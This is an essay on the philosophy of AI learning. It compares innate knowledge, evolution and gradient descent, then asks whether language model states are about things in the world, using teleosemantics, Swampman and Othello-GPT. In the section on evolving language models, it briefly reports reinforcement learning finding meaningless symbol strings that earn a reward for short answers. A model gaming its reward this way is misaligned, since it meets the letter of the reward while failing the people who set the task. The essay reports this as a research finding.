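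They also tested it on a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As each, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it could tell where a string should end only if the string had no more than 38 As. Yang and Piantadosi's program had learned the rule itself, so it would be right for any number of As.

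The objection shows that the network's bias is only a rough copy of the program's, but the same tests show that the bias is real. After seeing only ten strings, none with more than four As, the network could tell where strings with up to 51 As should end. The program's writers built in a preference for simple rules, and the network acquired something similar from examples.

Image recognition is a less artificial case. Engineers design convolutional networks to use the same weights at every position in a picture, so a network that learns to recognise a cat on the left can also recognise one on the right. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have much less of this built-in structure. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that more data could make up for the difference. Transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures,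 but as well or better when trained on between 14 million and 300 million.

### What deep learning shows about nativism

The traditional opponents of nativists are empiricists such as Locke, who hold that knowledge comes from experience. But both sides accept that people have some innate means of learning, since something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks don't, as the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence point out in a passage Ritchie quotes. The two sides disagree about how much of it is specific to particular subjects, such as grammar or faces. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus adds that nativists accept learning too. Even Chomsky's innate device for acquiring language has settings that depend on what the child hears.

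Cameron Buckner argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, supports a moderate empiricism, which rejects innate knowledge of particular subjects but accepts general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. Buckner notes that Locke and Hume also relied on such faculties. By this standard, engineers can build a lot into a network without abandoning empiricism. In *Linguistic Competence and New Empiricism in Philosophy and Science* (2023), Subotić goes further and argues that language models give reason to think people's grasp of language also comes from general mechanisms for learning patterns.

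Timothy Childers and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding in *Empiricism in the Foundations of Cognition* (2023) that deep learning, as it then stood, gave empiricists no strong encouragement. In *Nativism and Empiricism in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Robert Long treats the dispute as one about AI itself and asks how much subject-specific structure an artificial system needs. The answer could be different for people, since a child who hears 20 million words may need an innate grammar even if a model that reads trillions does not.

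Deep learning has given empiricists a strong case that a system can learn a great deal without innate knowledge of each domain. Transformers learn from text, pictures and sound with much the same architecture, and they acquire a great deal of grammar although nobody builds any in. The case that children learn this way is weaker, because it depends on evidence from small models trained on realistic data, which is still incomplete.

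People would still disagree about how specific a learner's starting point is if they stopped using the word "innate". The line between innate and acquired is less fundamental, because it depends on which period of learning we consider. McCoy and Griffiths's starting weights count as innate if we consider only the training on English, but as acquired if we include the earlier training on artificial languages. If an engineer had typed in the same weights by hand, the network would have learned the same English from the same sentences. Innate and acquired knowledge therefore don't differ in kind, if we judge by what a learner can come to know.

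When information arrives can still matter a great deal. If two grammars fit everything a child will ever hear equally well, only something already in the child can favour one of them, but it could have come from evolution or, in a machine, from earlier training. Its origin could make a difference in kind only if it affected what the learner's states are about or how they explain behaviour. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought it did, and denied that innate states guide behaviour in the way that learned beliefs do.

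## Evolution compared with gradient descent

A newborn's starting point comes from evolution, while nearly everything a language model can do at release comes from gradient descent. A fair comparison depends on whether pretraining corresponds to the learning a person does in a lifetime, the evolution that prepared the brain for that learning, or neither. A model needs vastly more words than a child to learn a language, so pretraining looks inefficient if we compare it with a lifetime of learning, but it looks quick if we compare it with evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years of animals' lives.

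### A poor substitute for evolution

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a reply to Patel's interview with Sutton, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) objects to Sutton's use of animals as examples of learning from scratch. A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't learn to do this so quickly by moving its muscles at random and waiting for rewards. Karpathy concludes that evolution has already given the zebra a working brain, and that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing or making small adjustments. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because engineers can't rerun evolution, but training on large amounts of internet text also gives a network something to start from.

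Karpathy compares the result to a ghost because it comes from imitating people's documents, and he doesn't think it is much like an animal. He thinks later training might make it more like one, but it might also remain as different from animals as planes are from birds.

Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from the same month, objected that evolution gives us a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA can't contain the connections of a finished brain, but answered that during pretraining a network both picks up facts and develops general procedures, including the ones behind in-context learning. These procedures are closer to what Patel says evolution provides. Karpathy would like to remove many of the facts and keep the procedures, because he suspects that models rely too much on what they have memorized.

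Patel's contrast is too sharp for some animals. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they inherit something more specific than a method of learning. Sometimes an animal inherits a framework and fills it in from experience. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they go.

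Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, point out that human babies' brains are not especially immature at birth compared with those of other species, yet babies stay helpless for a long time. They propose that babies spend this time learning general representations of the world that make later learning easier, as models do in pretraining. If so, pretraining is like infancy. Karpathy's analogy is a better fit for a zebra, which has to run almost as soon as it is born.

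### Byrnes's objection

In 2021 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes criticised a related use of the analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He argued against a forecast that an automated search, such as gradient descent, would design a machine with human-level intelligence, much as evolution designed the brain. He says the analogy holds only if the search does most of the design work, instead of adjusting a few settings in a system that people designed, and if the resulting system can think without the search running, just as people can answer questions without evolving further.

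Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome with the code that engineers write to train a network. On this view, training corresponds to a lifetime's learning, and the engineers take the place of evolution. He argues that automated search is good at producing programs that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in pictures. Learning algorithms, by contrast, run slowly, so testing millions of them takes a lot of computation, and they depend on a few simple principles that people can work out.

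Byrnes says the weakest point in his case is that a search might produce a system that knows a great deal from the start and can go on learning by itself. He acknowledges that GPT-3 had at least part of this combination, and that the evolution analogy might be reasonable if such a system succeeded. He was sceptical because the two abilities compete. A system that already knows what is in a biology textbook can pass a test on it without reading it, so training does little to improve its ability to learn from textbooks. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to store the textbook's contents.

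But a network predicts ordinary text better if it can learn from what it is reading. It can't know the detective's name in a novel it hasn't seen, for example, but it can pick up the name from the first chapter and use it to predict later ones. Gradient descent therefore favours learning from the input as well as storing facts, and in-context learning developed without any engineer writing the procedure. Byrnes also doubted that a network could keep extending its knowledge without changing its weights, though the mathematical proofs of 2026 may show that fixed networks can do more than he expected. He is still right that people designed the transformer and the training method, so engineers did part of what evolution did for us and gradient descent did another part.

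### What changes and what carries over

The three processes differ in several ways at once:

| | Evolution | A lifetime's learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes in a population | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| What guides the changes | Survival and number of offspring | Sensations, rewards and other people | The error on each token |
| What carries over | Genes | Whatever the learner remembers, until death | All the weights |
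| What the process favours | Leaving descendants | Disputed, but includes reward and accurate prediction | Accurate prediction of text |

Evolution gets very little information from each trial. An animal may live for years and do millions of things, but natural selection responds only to how many offspring the animal leaves. In pretraining, gradient descent can compute a slope for every weight from a single token. Zador says evolution succeeds despite its slowness only because it has drawn on quadrillions of individuals.

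Evolution also discards most of what animals learn. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation collectively go through billions of steps of learning and then die. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, Pope considers AI training more like one continuous lifetime, because training doesn't repeatedly erase the weights. Some learning does survive death, since young zebra finches copy adults' songs and people write books. Pretraining resembles education more than evolution in this respect, because it starts from those books. A model can therefore acquire what many generations of people learned, although none of it was ever in anyone's genes.

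Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training a network on labelled examples. An animal gets some of its abilities from evolution and learns others during its life, whereas a network with random starting weights has to get both kinds from its training data. He adds that "lifetime" and "experience" have no clear meaning for a network. I think pretraining is therefore best described as partly like evolution and partly like learning within a lifetime.

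### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. To specify which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need

37 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

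For comparison, one version of Meta's Llama 3, an older language model, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

| | Approximate size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.75 |
| Weights of Llama 3 (70 billion) | 140 |
| List of the brain's connections | 460,000 |

A genome therefore can't list the connections of a human brain. It could list those of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. However, the last figure in the table is the length of a list of connections, which may be much larger than the amount a brain knows. As Byrnes notes, 100 trillion connections in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. A short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", could produce a grid of any size.

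Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Human genes can't specify every detail of the brain's wiring, so they have to encode rules for it. Zador thinks general rules are more likely to work in new situations, so the small size of the genome may be an advantage.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with a small network that acted as the genome of a larger one. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the larger network briefly to recognise handwritten digits, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the small network's output as the larger network's new starting weights and repeated the cycle 500 times.

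The larger network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, about 322 times as many as the 1,973 in its genome. With weights taken directly from the genome and no further training, the network recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 98% after full training without a genome and 10% with random weights. A genome of 613 numbers still gave 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome had captured how the connections were arranged. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reported that networks built this way performed as well as directly trained ones on two other tasks and had much more compressible weights.

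The evidence that compression helps with new situations is mixed. The genome for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. In a deeper network trained on photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a compressed copy of the first layer helped with a new task, reading house numbers. The network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when it started with an exact copy of the layer. Compressed copies of the last two layers made learning slower.

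Networks with a genome also started at a higher level but then improved no faster than others. This counts against a strict version of Patel's claim that the genome passes on a way of learning. In these experiments, it mainly passed on an ability to do the task.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent. They acknowledge that feeding learned weights back into the genome is unrealistic, because animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. Their experiments therefore study the bottleneck. Whether real evolution would find similar genomes depends partly on how much mutation and selection differ from gradient descent.

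### How random changes reveal a slope

Suppose a network has a single weight, x, and its error is x². At x = 1 the slope of the error is 2, which gradient descent finds by calculation. Someone who can't do the calculation can try two small changes instead. The error is 1.21 at x = 1.1 and 0.81 at x = 0.9, so

estimated slope = (1.21 − 0.81) / 0.2 = 2

This is exactly right. For an error of x³, the same method gives 3.01 when the true slope is 3, and smaller changes would bring the estimate closer to 3.

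Methods called evolution strategies do this for all of a network's weights at once. They make many copies of the network, add random amounts to every weight in each copy, and measure each copy's error. For any one weight,

estimated slope = average of (error × random change) / variance of the random changes

In the example with x², the average is (1.21 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.02. Dividing this by the variance, 0.1² = 0.01, again gives an estimate of 2. Each copy's error also depends on the changes to all its other weights, but with enough copies these effects average out. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that for a broad class of problems the estimate approaches the true slope as networks get larger, if the random changes shrink fast enough.

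Evolution may need many trials, however. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that in a network with billions of weights, almost every random change is nearly at right angles to the best one. With a billion weights, the typical overlap is about 1 divided by the square root of a billion, or 0.00003. A single trial therefore gives very little information about how to change the weights, while gradient descent calculates the slope for every weight at once.

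Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a process more like natural selection. A program makes a small random change to every weight of a single network and keeps the new version only if the error hasn't increased. Whitelam and colleagues proved that as the changes get smaller, the average of many independent runs follows the path of gradient descent with steps of a fixed length. If harmful changes sometimes survive too, with a probability that falls exponentially with the harm they do, the average becomes ordinary gradient descent:

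average change in weight = −(βσ² / 2) × slope

Here σ is the typical size of a mutation and β is how strictly selection rejects harmful ones. In a simulation, a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a wave. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it.

The proof requires small mutations and an error that depends only on the weights. It doesn't cover populations whose members exchange information, or mutations that change a network's structure. Real evolution often breaks these conditions. Sex mixes the genes of different individuals, and how well an animal does depends on its rivals and predators, which are also evolving. A mutation in DNA replaces one letter with another, so it can't be arbitrarily small, though its effects may be. The result shows that mutation and selection can do the same thing as gradient descent,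 but not that animals evolved this way.

### Evolving a language model

Until recently, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies were hopeless for networks as large as language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to train existing models with between half a billion and 8 billion weights. At each step they made 30 randomly altered copies of a model, scored the copies' answers, and moved the weights towards the copies that did better than average. The task was to reach a target number using given numbers and basic arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.)

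Evolution raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best result from two standard reinforcement learning methods was 55.1%. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning reached at most 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues didn't establish why 30 copies are enough. They suggest that adapting a language model to a new task may require changes in relatively few directions, even though the model has billions of weights.

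When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, while the evolution strategy did not. They argue that an evolution strategy looks for weights that still work after small random changes, and that this way of earning the reward usually fails after such changes. Two later studies, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), report that evolution strategies increase the range of problems a model can solve.

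*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that training models with evolutionary strategies makes them forget earlier abilities. It also criticizes Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one dataset and not thoroughly checking what their models lost. *Hyper-ES* suggests a likely reason for the forgetting, which is that many small steps in irrelevant directions can still take a model far from where it started.

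These experiments all began with models that gradient descent had already pretrained. Sarkar and colleagues instead pretrained a small language model from scratch by mutation, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies at each step. Its calculations used only whole numbers, which can't change by tiny amounts, so it would be hard to train by gradient descent. At its best, the model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of new text (roughly one letter), compared with 8 for blind guessing. A transformer trained by a plain form of gradient descent needed 3.58. The result shows that mutation and selection can turn random weights into a simple language model. It doesn't show that mutation is the better method, because the two networks had different designs and developers normally use better versions of gradient descent.

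### Learning that guides evolution

Genes don't record what an animal learns, but learning can still influence which genes spread. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements gave any benefit. Each of an organism's 20 genes made a connection, left it out, or provided a switch that the organism could set during its life. The organism tried random switch settings in search of the right arrangement. Its offspring inherited its genes but not its settings.

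Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. An organism with 19 correct connections left no more descendants than one with ten, so selection could not favor partial solutions. Now suppose an organism can learn. If it has ten correct genes and ten switches, and makes 1,000 tries, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, it has about a 62% chance of finding the right arrangement. With eleven correct genes and nine switches, the chance is 86%. As Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection can then replace switches with correct genes a few at a time.

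Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. In the simulation, the effect gradually weakened because organisms with only a few switches left to learn could set them almost immediately. Some connections therefore remained learned, even though the right setting never changed.

Hinton and Nowlan also explain why it would be hard for animals to pass learning on directly through their genes. Some process would have to work backwards from the finished brain, through learning and development, to find genes that would produce it. Shuvaev and colleagues performed a calculation like this every time they trained their artificial genome. Pretraining doesn't need it, because developers copy the same weights that training adjusts.

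The simulation is deliberately extreme, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the Baldwin effect matters little if evolution can usually improve a trait step by step without it. But the example also shows that mutation and gradient descent both have trouble when near misses earn no reward. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would fail just as evolution did before learning during life created a slope for selection to follow.

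### The method and the target

Two of these experiments swap the usual pairings of method and target. Sarkar and colleagues used mutation to produce a network that predicts text. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent, with an artificial genome, to produce a simulated cheetah that could run well on its first attempt, somewhat like Karpathy's zebra. In both cases, the network's abilities depended mainly on what it had to do to score well. With enough computing power, a large model evolved on the internet's text would presumably be as much a ghost, in Karpathy's sense, as one trained by gradient descent.

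The choice of algorithm affects how many trials a learner needs, how erratic its progress is, how much it forgets and which of several good solutions it finds. In terms of what a learner can come to know, these are mostly differences of degree. Unlike mutation, gradient descent needs a slope, but engineers can often create one by adding randomness, as they do when a model tries different answers in reinforcement learning. The genomic bottleneck limits what one generation can pass to the next, and engineers can add such a limit to either method.

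Even if evolution and gradient descent are equivalent as algorithms, they have selected for different things. Spiders build webs because spiders that did so caught more food and left more descendants. A language model has its weights because they predicted text well and, after post-training, because they produced answers that earned rewards. During pretraining, the model never had to find food or avoid predators. This difference helps explain why a zebra can run soon after birth while a model finishes training with a knowledge of history. It may also affect what animals' and models' internal states are about, if a state's meaning depends on what it was selected to do.

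## Whether a state's history fixes what it is about

When a language model is asked for the capital of France, some pattern of activity inside it leads it to write "Paris". That internal state could be about the city, about the word "Paris" and how people use it, or about nothing until somebody reads the answer. According to teleosemantics, what the state is about depends on the process of evolution or learning that preserved it because of what it did. If that is right, a person and a model could both answer "Paris" while their internal states are about different things, because different processes shaped those states.

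### How a state can be wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the simplest theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, would make mistakes impossible. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because paper caused the state, the state would be about cats or crumpled paper, and the person would not be mistaken.

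Teleosemantics avoids this by using the biological idea of a function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart too deformed to pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective. Likewise, if a state has the function of carrying information about cats, it can fail to do so, and a mistake is a failure of this kind.

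The standard example is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This is usually a fly, but it may be a pellet an experimenter has thrown. Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first teleosemantic theories in 1984, looks at the part of the animal that uses the state, here the system for catching prey. That system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the state is about frog food, and that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

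Karen Neander thinks a frog's visual state is about small, dark, moving things rather than nutritious ones. Evolution selected the frog's eyes for responding to such things, and can't have selected them for responding to nutrition because they can't detect it. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet is seeing correctly, but a frog that attacks the experimenter's hand because of a certain kind of brain damage is not.

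Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in a kimu is about the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, arguing that a state need not be about what causes it.

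The Paris state raises a similar problem. Words cause it, and the city is far from the computer. Under Millikan's approach, we ask what had to be true for the state to be useful during training, and the answer depends on what the training rewarded.

### Dretske's case for individual learning

Fred Dretske thought it also matters whose history it is. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked how a state's meaning could affect what an animal does, since nerves and muscles respond only to physical causes. He distinguished two kinds of cause. When a room cools and a thermostat turns on the boiler, the cooling explains why the boiler started just then. An electrician's earlier work wiring the thermostat to the boiler explains why cooling has that effect. Dretske argued that meaning can explain behaviour in the second way, by explaining how a state came to have its connections.

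Suppose a young bird eats an orange-and-black butterfly, gets sick, and avoids such butterflies from then on. A state in its brain that responds to orange-and-black wings now makes the bird turn away. The state acquired this effect because it indicated the kind of butterfly that had made the bird sick. So what the state indicates helps explain why the bird turns away.

According to Dretske, a moth that dives when it hears a bat differs from an animal that has learned its response. The moth's genes connected the sound to the dive before it had ever heard a bat, and would have done so even if no bat had made that sound in its lifetime. Bats explain why moths with these genes survived, but Dretske took this to be a fact about the population, not the individual moth. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar point with the example of a school that admits only children who can already read.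 The entrance test explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can.

Dretske's view has the awkward consequence that meaning explains nothing an animal does by instinct. If he is right, the fact that a newborn zebra's state is about its mother doesn't help explain why it follows her. Neander also denied that natural selection is like an entrance test, because selection changes which animals become parents and so affects which genes a particular moth is likely to inherit. Even learned behaviour raises a difficulty. Once the bird's brain has its connections, they will turn it away from butterflies however they arose, so the explanation seems to depend on a past event and not on what the state means now.

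Pretraining changes the network's own connections, so by Dretske's standard it resembles the bird's learning more than the moth's inheritance. But companies run many copies of a trained network, and each copy gets its connections ready-made, as the moth does. It would be strange if meaning helped explain the original's answers but not those of its identical copies. This is a reason to doubt that an individual must have done the learning itself for meaning to help explain what it does.

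Dretske's earlier reason for requiring learning is more useful here. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacterium's magnet could then be misrepresenting where the mud is or correctly representing the local magnetic field, and its history doesn't seem to settle which. Dretske proposed that a state is clearly about the more distant thing only if the creature can learn any number of new signs of that thing.

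Language models connect many signs with one state. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. If a state responds equally to "the city on the Seine" and to a question about Paris in Japanese, it is not about any single word. However, Barry Loewer objected to Dretske that learning stops at death, so the state could be about a finite list of signs instead. A model's weights normally stop changing much earlier, when its developers release it.

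### Whether learning is selection

Evolution can't have given anyone a state with the function of tracking Paris, since the city is too recent. David Papineau therefore suggested that learning is also a selection process and can give states functions directly. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that much learning is not a selection process. In a selection process, things produce copies that vary, and the variations affect how many further copies they produce. Without copying there is only sorting. When waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, the rocks' hardness doesn't gain a function.

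Some learning may be a form of selection. A pigeon in a box pecks and scratches at random until it pecks a button that delivers food. It then pecks the button more and more often, so one behaviour multiplies while others die out. But the article's example of learning that is not selection is coming to believe that Paris is the capital of France. Someone reads the sentence on a page, stores what it means and forgets the typeface. She need not have considered and rejected London, and no belief produces copies of itself.

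Papineau might reply that selection gives functions to concepts, such as those of Paris and of a capital, and that beliefs get their functions from the concepts they contain. *Learning and Selection* answers that if a can-opener's handle, cog and blade came from other machines and fell together by accident, each part would still have its own function, but the whole would not be for opening cans.

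Pretraining is much like reading the sentence on the page. The network receives "The capital of France is Paris" and its weights change, but there are no rival states about Paris competing to be copied. Reinforcement learning during post-training is more like the pigeon's learning, because the model tries different answers and the rewarded ones become more frequent. So if functions require selection in this strict sense, a model could get them from post-training but probably not from pretraining.

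Defenders of teleosemantics have two ways to avoid this result. One is to loosen the definition of selection. Justin Garson counts a process as selection when it keeps some things and not others, even without copying, though anyone who accepts this definition has to explain why the rocks on a beach don't acquire functions. The other is to use Millikan's idea of a derived function. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has produced before, but the pattern is still for camouflage because evolution selected the mechanism that makes it. Beliefs could similarly derive their functions from the mechanisms that form them. Networks got their learning mechanism from engineers rather than evolution, but artefacts have functions too. The function of the Paris state would then be whatever gradient descent was supposed to achieve by producing it.

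### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy with them. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics none of his states is about anything. The theory implies that he has no beliefs about philosophy and that his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood.

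Many people find this hard to believe. Everyone agrees that Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding or correctly believe that Davidson's house is his own, but they disagree about whether he can have any true or false thoughts at all.

Dretske replied with another accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we want to say it is broken. If we are wrong about the car because it looks designed, we may be wrong about Swampman for the same reason.

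Other defenders of teleosemantics, including Millikan and Neander, compare thought with water. The liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth looks and tastes like water but isn't water, because it isn't H₂O. Similarly, Swampman's states may look like thoughts but not be thoughts, because they lack the necessary history. This reply works only if history makes something a thought in the way that being H₂O makes something water, so it defends teleosemantics against the objection without supporting the theory.

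The Swampman case is harder to dismiss when we consider whether he feels anything. Many philosophers think that what someone feels depends only on the present state of their body. If so, Swampman experiences red when he looks at a red rose. It then seems to him that he is seeing something red, and this experience is presumably about something. Dretske accepted that Swampman feels nothing. The earlier case in which lightning rearranges Mary's brain doesn't raise this problem, because she already had a history of other thoughts and sensations.

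Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe a similar case for language models. Developers train one network normally, while another starts with random weights that happen to match the trained network's exactly. For a network with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is 1 in 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion. Both networks answer "Paris", but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained network's state is about the city. The other has no history that would make "Paris" correct and "Lyon" incorrect, though even brief further training could begin to provide one.

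The two networks can do and learn exactly the same things. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the networks still differ in kind when judged by what their states are about. No experiment on the finished networks could reveal this difference, so it gives no reason to expect better answers from one than from the other.

### Doing without history

Structural accounts allow Swampman to have thoughts. They hold that states are about something if the relations among them match relations in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activity of Meta's Llama 2 models while the models processed its name. The Paris state could be about Paris because it has the right position on such an internal map.

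However, a match alone doesn't settle what a map is about, because many things can match the same map. In a straight line, Paris is about 390 kilometres from Lyon and 660 from Marseille, and Lyon and Marseille are about 280 kilometres apart. Three lamp posts 39, 66 and 28 metres apart have the same arrangement, but the map isn't about lamp posts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore adds that a system must exploit the match, so that the match explains its success at some task. If a model uses its map to tell a user that Lyon is nearer to Paris than Marseille is, it succeeds because the map matches France. Gurnee and Tegmark's estimates show that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it.

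The article also raises the difficulty that a text-only model's task appears to be producing text, so its success might depend on matching patterns in people's writing about France. The article still concludes that such models may represent things in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They consider several leading theories of representation, including structural theories and theories that require a state to carry information about what it represents, and argue there is strong evidence that models' internal activity meets the theories' conditions.

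Other accounts rely on how a speaker uses words. Inferentialists hold that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning, such as the step from "She is in Paris" to "She is in France". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that this view suits text-only models, which can access truths about the world only through the people who supply their training data and ratings. On this view, reference is part of the practice of using language and doesn't require a separate link to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think roles in reasoning may be enough to give "and" its meaning, but not "Paris", which stands for something outside language.

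Swampman could have the same internal map as Davidson and make the same inferences, so structural accounts fit most people's reaction to him. They have more trouble explaining error. Suppose a model's map puts Paris south of Lyon. It could be an inaccurate map of France or an accurate map of some other arrangement. A structural theorist can say it is a map of France because the model's task is to answer questions about France, but something has to determine what the task is. For an animal or a network, the most natural candidate is its history, so a structural account may also need some history.

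### Two routes to the city

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and selection, which for them includes learning, must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text, much as most people can think about enriched uranium though they know of it only from others.

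The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining directly rewards only the prediction of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns post-training on people's preferences. In a common method called direct preference optimization, a judge compares two answers, such as "Paris" and "Lyon". For each answer, the training program divides the new probability by the probability before this stage of training. In its simplest form, the loss is

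loss = −log (ratio for the preferred answer / sum of the two ratios)

Both ratios start at 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Paris" and halves that of "Lyon", the loss falls to −log (2 / 2.5), or about 0.22. When judges prefer true answers, training keeps internal states that help the model give them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking facts, and that a model with such states can be right or wrong about Paris.

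They argue more cautiously that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe the world than facts to describe. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 kinds of sentence about capitals, each used for 100 countries. A network would have to store 100,000 items to memorise every sentence, but only 1,100 if it stored the 100 facts and the 1,000 kinds of sentence separately. Training therefore tends to favour states that track the facts behind the sentences.

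Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, but developed states that encode which squares are empty and who owns the disc on each occupied square. When Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the state for one disc from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves to suit the altered board. This shows that the network uses these states, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's estimates could not show that the internal map is used.

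Coelho Mollo and Millière claim this only for limited domains, and Othello is an especially favourable one. A program had generated most of the games at random, so the states usually had no physical boards to be about, only positions in an abstract game. A list of moves also determines the position, whereas people can write anything they like about Paris. The case for the Paris state therefore depends mostly on post-training.

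### Facts, words and other people's beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects both routes. It argues that the states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that after fine-tuning they represent what people believe instead. On this account, the Paris state is first about which words occur with "Paris" in text, and later about what people believe about Paris. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, similarly argues that models represent a class of appropriate texts constructed by their makers, and don't directly represent the world.

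An example where a common belief is false helps to assess this. Paris is about three degrees further north than Montreal. Suppose most people who write about the two cities assume the opposite, because Montreal has much colder winters. Pretraining then rewards a model for predicting that Montreal is further north. Judges in post-training reward the same mistake if they share it, but a judge who checks an atlas rewards the true answer.

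Pretraining does not select for truth, which supports the first half of the objection. The second half is weaker. A well-informed judge rewards "Paris" as the capital of France because she believes it, and she believes it because it is true. Her belief and the fact both help explain why the model's state survived training, just as the look of flies and their food value both help explain why the frog's state survived evolution. The critics take the state to be about the nearer cause, as Neander does for the frog, while Coelho Mollo and Millière take it to be about the more distant one, as Millikan does. Anyone who thinks the frog's state is about food therefore has a reason to think the model's is about the city, at least where judges check the facts.

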